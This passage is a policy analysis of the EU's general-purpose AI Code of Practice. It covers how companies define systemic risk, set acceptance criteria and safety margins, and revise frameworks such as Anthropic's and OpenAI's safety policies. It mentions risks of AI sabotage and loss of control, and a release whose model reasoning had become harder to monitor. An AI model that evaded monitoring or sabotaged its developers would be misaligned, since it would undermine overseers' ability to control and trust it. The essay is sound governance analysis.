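The wording of the Act supports the letter's argument less than the letter suggests. The Act's definition of systemic risk begins with a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, a phrase the letter never quotes. The letter also omits the passage on weapons and cyberattacks from the middle of its quotation of recital 110. The drafters' narrower reading therefore has real support in the text, and negotiators' later recollections can't change what the legislators adopted.

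But the negotiators could make a stronger argument from the rules on designation. The Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk category because of its reach, even if its training took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. If every systemic risk had to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, a very popular but less capable model could enter the category and have no systemic risks to assess, which the legislators can hardly have wanted. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* makes the practical version of this argument, that harm to rights can result simply from the wide adoption of AI models and is already happening.

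The drafters' other reason, that existing laws deal with these harms better, is plausible for the biased hiring model. The employer decides how to use the ranking, and the supplier of the hiring software can test it on real applications. CDT went through the laws that the drafters named and found gaps in each:

- The AI Act's rules on systems mostly apply to high-risk uses, so a product built on the same model can fall outside them.
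- A supplier of a high-risk system has to manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design or technical information, which may exclude a flaw in the underlying model.
- Regulators decide case by case whether data protection law applies to a model.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines, and not every developer of a model with systemic risk runs one.
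- The Digital Markets Act covers designated gatekeepers and requires no assessment of risks to fundamental rights.

CDT's second point is somewhat overstated, since the supplier of hiring software could choose another model or remove names from the model's input. But the supplier would need to know about the bias first. CDT pointed out that the third draft required developers to document their measures for detecting bias, but not to share that documentation with the companies that build on their models.

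The drafters' argument that other laws cover these risks has also weakened. The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which include hiring software, to December 2027 at the earliest. Data protection and equality laws still apply to biased hiring, but the AI Act's rules meant to address it do not yet apply.

A broad duty to protect society could also threaten rights. In May 2024, before work on the Code began, Calvet-Bademunt and Barata (2024) warned in *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act* that the Commission, a political body, could use the vague phrase "society as a whole" to suppress particular views on contested subjects such as the war between Israel and Hamas. A signatory that tried to prevent every harm from "false content", one of the examples in Appendix 1.1, might well train its model to avoid legitimate arguments. The risk is smaller for biological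 weapons, where far fewer people have a lawful reason to ask for detailed instructions. The risk to legitimate speech is a reason to define social harms carefully, but only a weak reason against measuring bias in a hiring tool.

The final Code moved partway back towards the critics' position. The third draft had listed risks to rights for "potential consideration", while the final text requires signatories to put such risks through the identification process. It also added public mental health and the concentration of power to the examples, and "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the list of things a model's capabilities could cause. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Benifei welcomed important provisions on fundamental rights but said that providers had also won important concessions. WITNESS,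 a human rights group, complained in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that private-sector interests had taken priority.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, which supports the Code, counts the four risks that providers must assess as an advance on existing practice, in which developers chose their own. That is fair, particularly for manipulation, which most company frameworks left out. But it doesn't answer the complaint about rights, because providers still judge for themselves which other risks are systemic and so must be assessed.

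OpenAI's public document gives an early indication of how a provider may use that judgement. It covers only the four named risks, and its definition of systemic risk centres on severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A model that treated a million job applicants unfairly, one at a time, might never cause such an incident. OpenAI may have considered discrimination and rejected it for good reasons, but those would appear in a Model Report that the public can't see. If other signatories also cover only the four named risks, the five broad types in Appendix 1.1 will have made little practical difference.

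## Who decides what level of risk is acceptable?

Once a company has decided that a risk is systemic, it must also decide how much of that risk to accept. Commitment 4 of the Code governs this decision, but the Code never defines "acceptable". Each signatory writes its own acceptance criteria, applies them to its own model and goes ahead if the model meets them. The company makes the initial judgment, but the AI Office can dispute the criteria or the result.

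### How the decision works

Measures 4.1 and 4.2 of the Code, by Samwald and colleagues, take a signatory through five steps:

1. For each systemic risk, it defines capability tiers, or other criteria where the Code allows them.
2. It describes how it will use them to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
3. It justifies why using them in this way ensures that the risks are acceptable.
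4. It applies the criteria to the model, with a safety margin.
5. It continues to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

The limit a company sets is the combination of abilities and safeguards it is willing to accept, rather than a tier alone. For example, it might accept the risk from a model that could help a novice make a weapon, as long as the model had strong filters and users had to pass identity checks.

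For the AI Office, the requirement to justify the criteria matters most. It implies some standard outside the EU Framework, because there would be nothing to justify if "acceptable" only meant "within the company's own criteria". The AI Office could therefore argue that a company had followed its criteria exactly and still accepted too much risk. But it would have little text to support that argument. The Code's recitals endorse both proportionality and the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when scientific evidence is incomplete, but they don't explain how much risk either would allow.

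CSET describes the decision as a comparison between the company's risk estimates and its criteria. This is harder than it sounds because an estimate covers how probable and how severe a harm is, while a tier mainly describes what a model can do. The company therefore has to explain how the two relate.

Overall risk is even harder to judge. If a company put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% for each of the four named risks, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 4%. A company might accept a 1% chance but not a 4% chance. If it had rated the four risks in words, as the Code allows, it couldn't calculate the combined chance.

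### A model just below the line

The safety margin has to allow for the possibility that the model will become more capable after the assessment, that the tests underestimated it, or that the safeguards will fail.

Suppose a company's second tier for cyber offence begins when a model solves 50 out of 100 expert hacking challenges. Below that tier, the company considers the risk acceptable with its ordinary safeguards. At that tier or above, it accepts the risk only if it limits the model's hacking abilities to verified customers. Its new model solves 46 challenges, so without a safety margin the company could release it to everyone.

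But when outsiders tested the company's previous model, they got it to solve five more challenges than the company's own staff had. A coding tool that the company plans to add next month raised that model's score by another four. If the company adds both figures as a margin, it has to treat the new model as having scored 55. That puts the model above the tier, so the company must restrict its hacking abilities and assess the risk again before release.

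A rival with the same model and a three-point margin would have released it to everyone. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate". It also does not clearly require the company to choose the margin before seeing the score, although a company that chooses afterwards can pick a margin that gives the answer it wants. With only 100 challenges, chance could easily move the score by five points, so a three-point margin looks too small even if the tests had no other flaws.

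Measure 4.2 does close one loophole. A company must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, so it couldn't ignore the coding tool just because it planned to release the model a month earlier.

### Why companies had the first say before the Code

Platform law and company frameworks both let the company decide how much risk is acceptable, though for different reasons. Article 35 of the Digital Services Act requires reasonable and proportionate measures but sets no numerical limit on harm. Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, treats this flexibility as a deliberate and defensible choice, because it lets regulators and experts adapt their idea of good risk management as circumstances change. Government-set limits would also carry a danger, because a government that could prescribe how much harm to "civic discourse"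 a platform may allow could use that power against its critics.

The developers who wrote the first company frameworks set their own risk thresholds because nobody else had set any. The Seoul commitments of 2024 left each company to decide what level of risk was intolerable. The companies also ran most of the tests that showed whether a model had reached a threshold.

The companies also kept the final decision on whether a risk was acceptable. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared company policies with Measure 4.2 and found that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI still made the decision, with some board oversight. Meta gave the decision to a "leadership team" without specifying its members. xAI did not explain how it decided, but argued that the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark.

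The free speech argument applies only partly to the AI Act. It is relevant to harmful manipulation, where an official limit could affect which political arguments a model makes. It is much weaker for biological weapons or stolen model weights, where the case for company discretion must rest on another reason, such as the company's better knowledge of its model.

### When a promise becomes a legal yardstick

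A developer that breaks a voluntary promise may lose the trust of its customers and staff. A signatory that ignores its own acceptance criteria also gives the AI Office evidence that it may have breached Article 55, and such breaches can be fined. At least once a year, a signatory must assess whether it has followed its EU Framework, including any lapses and the reasons for them.

Enforcement makes a company's promise more credible, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. A precise, cautious threshold is easiest to enforce against the company that wrote it, so a company worried about fines might prefer a high or vague one. Companies have weakened their promises even without that pressure. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), outside reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened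 or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

The Code limits companies' discretion by requiring that tiers be measurable, that criteria be justified and that the whole EU Framework be "state-of-the-art". However, the state of the art in setting risk limits is largely whatever the leading companies do. If they all chose lenient criteria, the AI Office would find it hard to single out one of them.

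The AI Office can check fairly easily whether a company followed its own rules. In the hacking example, it would need the score, the tier and the margin. It is much harder to say whether the tier should have started at 50 challenges or at 30, because the answer depends on how much harm people are willing to risk to get a more useful model.

### How much risk do company policies accept?

Existing policies would be little help to the AI Office on that question, judging by SaferAI's December 2025 study of the twelve companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit. SaferAI graded the policies against 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. A company got 0% for not mentioning a practice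 and 100% for an exemplary commitment, and lost marks for phrases such as "we may consider". Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported SaferAI's earlier ratings from July 2025, which also used 65 criteria.

SaferAI later revised the text to mention the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, but Anthropic's score is still for its May 2025 policy.

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and the Emirati company G42 with 24%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. Its lowest score in any group of criteria would have been 39%, for analysing and evaluating risk, which includes risk tolerance.

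Several of SaferAI's findings bear directly on what signatories must now do:

| What Measure 4.1 requires | What SaferAI found in company policies |
|---|---|
| Measurable tiers | Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical risk thresholds |
| A way to decide whether a risk is acceptable | No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity |
| A justification that the criteria keep risk acceptable | No company scored above 50% for showing that its thresholds and safeguards kept risk within its limits |
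| Allowance for safeguards that fail | No company scored above 10% for numerical standards on safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attacks |

A few companies described the harm they wanted to prevent without giving the probability they would accept. OpenAI's definition of severe harm began at thousands of deaths, while xAI's figures were more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A company could accept a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance of such harm without contradicting its policy.

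Google DeepMind used the phrase "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. It also declined to set acceptance criteria for its thresholds for misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers didn't intend, because it considered those thresholds exploratory. A signatory could not omit these criteria from its EU Framework, since loss of control is one of the four risks for which it must have tiers. No company documented a process for setting its risk tolerance, and almost none mentioned seeking outside guidance.

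SaferAI graded what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did, and didn't judge whether their thresholds were set at the right level. It calls its criteria aspirational. It also helped write G42's framework, which it ranked third. The exact ranking therefore deserves little weight, but anyone can check the policies and see that the probabilities are missing. The companies' EU Frameworks may contain more, but the public can't see them in full.

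SaferAI suggests that companies got low marks on risk analysis because good methods for setting and measuring tolerance for AI risk may not exist yet. Companies could already appoint risk officers and set up audit committees as banks do, so their weak scores on governance may mean that they chose not to.

### The case for letting companies set the criteria

Regulators may lack the methods to set an acceptable level of risk for AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body for AI developers, contrasts AI with aviation. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of accidents and understand how aircraft fail. AI has no comparable records, may fail in ways nobody has seen, and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. A developer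 has also trained and tested its model for months before any official sees it.

This argument comes from an interested party, but the difference is real. Still, a lack of experience doesn't have to rule out official limits. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD account of discussions connected with the AI Action Summit, some participants answered that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

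Speed is another reason to let companies go first. A number written into law can become outdated. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, now covers models far behind the frontier. The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended reviewing it at regular intervals, such as every two years. In that time, a hacking test can go from nearly impossible to too easy to be useful, and a company can replace its test much faster than the EU can amend a law. Anthropic made a similar point when it praised California's SB 53 for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". But that statement is about flexibility in how companies make a model safe, which is different from letting them decide how safe it has to be.

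Supporters of company-written criteria can also point out that the AI Office reviews them, but how useful that review is depends on the office's staff. In their July 2025 statement, published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They warned that its existing staff were excellent but few, and so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. They recommended a separate foresight unit to do this. A reviewer without time to study the latest models would have to take much of a company's justification on trust.

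### The case against

The obvious objection to letting a company decide is that it earns money from the release. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Of 379 people invited, 166 took part, mostly in the weeks before the Code's first draft appeared. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, and that governments should be able to enforce them. They also saw conflicts of interest as a problem, because a company might underestimate a risk, intentionally or not, to stay below its threshold.

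Schuett and colleagues didn't ask in their survey whether thresholds were a good idea, and they admit that it may have implied that they were. The survey still offers limited support for the Code, which gives both the company and the regulator a role. But under the Code, the regulator reviews a threshold that the company has already chosen, and by then the company may have made most of the decision.

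Griffin describes how this can go wrong under the Digital Services Act, where a platform has to choose from a huge number of possible risks and remedies and has an incentive to prefer the cheapest. It can relabel something it already does for commercial reasons, such as hiding content that advertisers dislike, as a measure to protect children. This can happen without bad faith, because even sincere compliance staff depend on data and tools that the company built for business. Over time, regulators may come to see the companies' habits as the standard. An AI developer could do something similar by choosing risk tiers that match the safeguards it has already built.

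Outsiders also can't easily compare thresholds. An attack that killed 500 people and did little economic damage would count as a catastrophe by xAI's figures but not by OpenAI's. But in the public summary of its EU Framework, OpenAI uses a figure of 50 deaths. Participants in the OECD discussions also said that translating between thresholds is difficult. Some company policies let a developer relax its safeguards when competitors lack them, so the risk it accepts can depend on what competitors do.

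The people exposed to the risk have no say in it. A company's shareholders gain if a release goes well, while much of the harm from an epidemic or a failed power grid would fall on people who had never used the model. Griffin argues that talk of risk to "the public" hides who gains and who loses. Even the Frontier Model Forum concedes that setting risk thresholds will involve "difficult discussions around normative tradeoffs". If the choice is about values as well as engineering, technical expertise alone can't justify leaving it to the developer.

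### A public list of judgement calls

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, published on 2 November 2026, Martino Lena proposes a way to expose these choices without dictating them. The AI Office would maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which providers must make value judgements. Providers would list each decision and the principles behind it under the taxonomy's headings. Lena suggests introducing the taxonomy in the next revision of the Code.

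Martino Lena gives three examples from recent releases. When GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous request in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. OpenAI thereby chose to risk overestimating the model's abilities rather than missing one. It also released Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute before release, then promised a few days later to have outside evaluators work inside the company. These decisions may be defensible, but in Lena's view they are not purely technical, and companies have no duty to present them as choices.

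The AI Office should already receive some of this information, because a Model Report must include details of the safety margin and how the company scored its tests. The taxonomy would add common headings, so officials could compare companies and spot outliers. It could also cover judgements that the Code doesn't single out, such as when to stop testing. In the hacking example, officials would see at once that one company had used a nine-point margin and its rival a three-point one.

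They would not know from the taxonomy which margin was right. If most companies used three points, the more careful company might even look overly cautious by comparison. The proposal deals well with hidden choices, and to some extent with incomparable ones, but the provider would still decide, so the conflict of interest would remain.

### Limits set by a regulator

Others want someone outside the company to set the limit. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* argues that advanced AI should be subject to strict risk thresholds, like other high-risk technologies. It notes that the United States passed a safety law for federal dams in 1978 only after several had failed, and suggests that AI's lack of regulation fits this pattern.

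*Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives numbers for events that kill at least 1,000 people, drawing on existing literature about tolerable risks to society. The maximum tolerable frequency in that literature ranges from one event in 10,000 years to one in ten billion years, and a "broadly acceptable" frequency is generally a hundred times lower. IAPS tentatively recommends that Anthropic use the maximum tolerable range for its ASL-4 threshold and the "broadly acceptable" range for ASL-3, and thinks the company's existing thresholds probably allow more risk than that. Ultimately, IAPS wants a government or industry body to standardise the thresholds.

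The strictest of these maximum figures is a million times lower than the loosest, so a regulator would have to make a political choice. But a regulator could limit the total risk from all developers, which no company can do. If ten developers each accepted a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, society would face a chance of about 1 in 1,000 a year, even though each developer had kept to its own limit.

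Nobody can yet show that a model stays within a given limit on risk, because the estimates are too uncertain. One answer is for the regulator to set the level of harm and probability that society will tolerate, and for each company to work out which capabilities and safeguards would keep its model within that level. SaferAI's criteria follow the same order, starting with a stated tolerance and then requiring measurable thresholds that keep risk below it. The company would still need to make many uncertain judgements, but it would no longer decide how much risk is acceptable.

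The AI Office may be able to move in this direction without a new Code, because signatories recognise that the safety chapter must follow the Office's guidance on the AI Act. It could, for example, publish a minimum list of harms that every company's criteria must cover, or a method for choosing safety margins. A numerical limit would be harder to defend in court, since neither the Act nor the Code contains one. Griffin warns that, under the Digital Services Act, the prospect of a lawsuit from a rich company could push the Commission towards legally safe interpretations. Under the AI Act, the Commission would face the same companies or similar ones.

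## What happens to the EU duties when companies rewrite their policies?

A company that writes its own acceptance criteria can also rewrite them. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In the February 2026 version, it dropped the promise to pause, the most distinctive part of the original. Anthropic has also signed the Code, and its EU Framework is a separate document from its voluntary policy. A change in one can still affect the other, because signatories are judged under the Code partly by what other developers do.

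### A standard that moves with the industry

In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks. The "state of the art" goes beyond best practice. Signatories' EU Frameworks, model tests, risk modelling and risk estimates must be at least state of the art. Many other duties require "appropriate" measures, which are those suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether best practice, state of the art or something newer.

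These definitions let the standard rise without anyone amending the Code. Suppose one company publishes a better way to bring out hacking skills that a model doesn't normally show. The Code requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's abilities, so the company's rivals would soon have to use the new method or one as good. Once most of them accept it as the best method available, it becomes best practice, and the state of the art then means methods that improve on it.

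The standard can also fall, and promises to stop training are easier to lose from it than tests are. A good test is still useful after companies stop paying for it, because outside researchers can keep using and improving it. But no experiment can show at what level of danger a company should stop training, so the main evidence of accepted practice is what companies promise. If every provider dropped its promise to pause, a signatory without one could argue that it was in line with its peers.

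One of the Code's recitals also allows a more efficient method to count as an advance in the state of the art if a provider can demonstrate equal or better safety. A company could therefore defend replacing a strict promise with a looser one, but only if it showed that the result was at least as safe.

### Duties that stay put

Some of the Code's duties don't depend on what other companies do. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory can proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, even if the rest of the industry has become less careful.

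The Code even preserves a practice that Anthropic invented and then abandoned. Anthropic's early policy promised to define the next safety level before the company built models at the current one. On 31 March 2025, three weeks after the Code's third draft, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next level's tests in advance, explaining that its thresholds did not fall naturally into levels. The final Code, published that July, still requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. As a signatory, Anthropic now has a duty to the AI Office that is close to the commitment it removed from its own policy.

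Measure 1.3 governs changes to the EU Framework. A signatory must keep the document up to date and at least state of the art. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the text changed. The signatory must also assess the EU Framework every 12 months, counted from the model's release, or sooner if it has reason to think the document has become inadequate or is not being followed. A serious incident or near miss can be such a reason, even if it involved a similar model from another company.

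In the assessment, the signatory checks whether its processes suit the risks of its models, both now and as it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. It also lists and explains any failures to follow the EU Framework and plans how to avoid more.

Anthropic's experience with its first policy shows what such an assessment might contain. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that its tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer it had promised. It judged the added risk to be minimal. Its new policy extended the testing interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed work. It also replaced the buffer with a more general requirement because nobody could yet predict the right size with confidence.

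A signatory in the same position today would record both failures, enter the changes and the reasons for them in its changelog, and give the AI Office the new text within five business days. The AI Office could then ask why the signatory had responded to a missed deadline by setting a longer one. Anthropic had a reasonable answer, but another company might not. Under Measure 1.3, a signatory that weakens its policy must tell the regulator and give a reason, but it does not need the regulator's consent.

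### How Anthropic gave up the promise to pause

In May 2025, Anthropic still called its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, reports that the rewrite was led by Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023.

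Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused to improve its safeguards and the others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

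The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The difference is clearest for a model that could help moderately resourced teams, backed by experts, develop new chemical or biological weapons with the potential for far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. Its much more demanding recommendation for the industry is that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe. Making that argument would probably require security close to RAND's Security Level 4. Anthropic aspires to follow the recommendation but "cannot commit" to doing so alone.

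Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for the weaker promises. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets non-binding public goals. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the remaining risk from its models and explains whether their benefits justify it. If Anthropic thinks that AI systems like its own are imposing a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors. If its small contribution is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

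An appendix sets out three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay its own models until it does.
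- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The appendix commits Anthropic to a delay only if Anthropic is clearly winning the race or if every developer is careful. It doesn't commit Anthropic to a delay in the most likely case, a close race in which some developers are careful and others aren't.

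Anthropic later softened this impression without changing the conditions. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could still pause in other circumstances, and the July text adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications, which seems right because the company could always pause voluntarily. Other revisions strengthened oversight a little. The Trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public version.

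Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research three times in five months. In February, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In April, Anthropic replaced this with two alternatives: a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of progress, plausibly caused by AI. In July, it specified that the threshold would not be met if AI was only offsetting a slowdown from other causes. A regulator would find it hard to hold a company to a threshold that changes this often, though each change has a sensible explanation and Anthropic admits that the idea has "proven difficult to operationalize".

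Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the rewrite, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they came to see it more favourably. The old policy already had an escape clause, which by the policy's second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones. The strict promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could force a costly pause. They thought it better to be honest about such limits than to leave a promise in the policy that the company would not follow. They still worried that other developers would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

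Mowshowitz was less forgiving, and wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both reactions can be right, because an honest account of a weak commitment is useful to a regulator, but people who took a job at Anthropic or argued against regulation because of the earlier promise have a fair complaint.

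The new policy would not work as an EU Framework:

| | Anthropic's policy from February 2026 | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Also nuclear and radiological threats, cyber offence and harmful manipulation |
| Future safeguards | Anthropic's own plans, plus recommendations for the industry | What the company would need to do at each tier |
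| Reports | Every three to six months, on all public models | For each new model, around its release |
| Reason to proceed | Benefits that justify the risks, sometimes after comparison with competitors | Risks that are acceptable |

The new policy may nevertheless help the AI Office. The Code defines best practice as what providers *accept* as best, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic's recommendations are a detailed public statement of what a leading provider thinks would keep risks low, so the AI Office could cite them as evidence when another signatory, or Anthropic itself, offers less. One company's opinion can't establish what providers in general accept. Anthropic would also reply that some of these measures aren't feasible for a company acting alone, though it would find it awkward to deny that they were the best ones.

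### Can a signatory point to its competitors?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also lets the company lower its requirements for a kind of risk if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

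OpenAI thus starts with strict safeguards and may relax them, while Anthropic now starts with looser ones and may tighten them. OpenAI's condition that it stay more careful than the other developer would not stop a general decline. If every company followed the same rule, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company, which would in effect set the standard for all.

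Suppose a rival has released a model for free download that can help a novice make a known biological weapon. A signatory has a new model with the same ability, and attackers can still bypass its filters. The signatory might argue that its model adds little danger, because anyone who wants this help can already get it.

The Code leaves some room for that argument. A signatory must assess the risks "stemming from the model", and the Code describes the biological risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers. If a rival's model has already lowered those barriers, a similar model may not lower them much further. Commitment 6 applies similar reasoning to theft by exempting a model that is weaker than one anybody can download. But the Code has no such exemption for safety measures, and it is hard to prove that a new model adds little risk. It might be easier to use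 or make fewer mistakes, and either could matter a great deal to a novice.

The signatory might also argue that if it held back, less careful developers would take the lead. This is Anthropic's collective action argument, and it fits the Code badly because it concerns the company's influence on the rest of the industry, whereas Measure 4.2 concerns the risks of the model. A signatory could try to write the argument into its acceptance criteria, because the Code never defines "acceptable". It would then have to justify how those criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable. Arguing that the alternative is worse doesn't do that, because a risk can be worth taking for strategic reasons and still be too high.

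Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from the whole industry. If Anthropic did so in a Risk Report about a model on the EU market, the AI Office could use the admission as evidence that the company had breached Measure 4.2. That would help enforcement, but it would also give the company's lawyers a reason to make the next report less frank.

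### One document for the company, another for the regulator

Companies have begun to keep their voluntary policies separate from the documents they write for regulators. Anthropic wants its Responsible Scaling Policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and it addresses further legal requirements in other documents, the main one being its Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Anthropic's account of its voluntary commitments, this framework covers California's law and "other regulatory requirements", while the scaling policy reflects what the company thinks best practice should be.

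Anthropic's compliance framework, introduced in December 2025, listed cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risks of sabotage and loss of control. It also described a tiered system for evaluating models. Two months later, Anthropic stopped defining future safety levels in its voluntary policy and dropped nuclear and radiological threats from it. The compliance framework therefore kept more of the original design than the voluntary policy where that design began. The December list did not include manipulation, but by September 2026 Anthropic was testing models against a tier for it.

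OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which serves as both the public summary of its EU Framework and the framework that California requires. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law. The new document applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties. In it, OpenAI also acknowledges a debt to METR's 2023 proposal for responsible scaling policies, which explicitly links the public summary of its EU Framework to the earlier development of company policies.

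Under the OpenAI document, if a model's remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, OpenAI won't deploy it without further measures that reduce them enough. The sections on judging and reducing risk make no allowance for competitors. The tier for helping novices make biological or chemical weapons is defined by how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release of a dangerous model in 2026 would not make OpenAI's model count as less helpful.

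But OpenAI leaves itself plenty of discretion, because it uses a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a tier. Most of its tiers for loss of control are exploratory, and its approach to harmful manipulation is even less developed. The document is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI will do about weapons and hacking than about the other two risks the Code names.

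It is harder to tell whether Google and the French company Mistral AI each keep one document or two. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute judged Google by its voluntary policy, comparing Google DeepMind's ordinary Frontier Safety Framework with the Code. Mistral still had no published framework in mid-2026.

### California's parallel law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also makes company frameworks compulsory. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, ten times the EU threshold, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to METR's guide to frontier AI laws, these larger developers must each publish a "frontier AI framework" describing their approach to catastrophic risk. They must also follow their frameworks, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

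Williams and Freund describe AI companies' own safety policies as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU rules. This is easy to believe for SB 53, which requires the kind of public framework that companies had promised in Seoul, with thresholds and safeguards, and penalizes companies that ignore theirs.

California's SB 53 has simpler rules than the EU for companies that weaken their frameworks. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, whereas the Code requires it to publish only a summary, and only where necessary. However, SB 53 sets no general standard of acceptable risk, so a company could replace a strict threshold with a lenient one as long as it published its reasons and followed the new version. Under the Code, it would also have to show that the lenient threshold kept risks acceptable and that its EU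 Framework was still state of the art.

Using one document for both laws can blur this difference. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk takes its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion from California's definition of catastrophic risk. The part of its loss-of-control category about conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it comes from the same California definition. Its descriptions of cyber offence and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats follow the EU Code almost word for word.

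Borrowing from both laws saves work, and OpenAI's definition gives the deaths and damage only as examples. But the AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths, and its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so a company can't rely on California's figures to decide which risks need attention in Europe.

### What has the AI Office asked for?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, had found the supervisors very cooperative before the requests. The requests suggested that the AI Office now expected providers to have their documents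 ready, and to have either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. If so, the Code is becoming the standard even for companies that refused to sign it.

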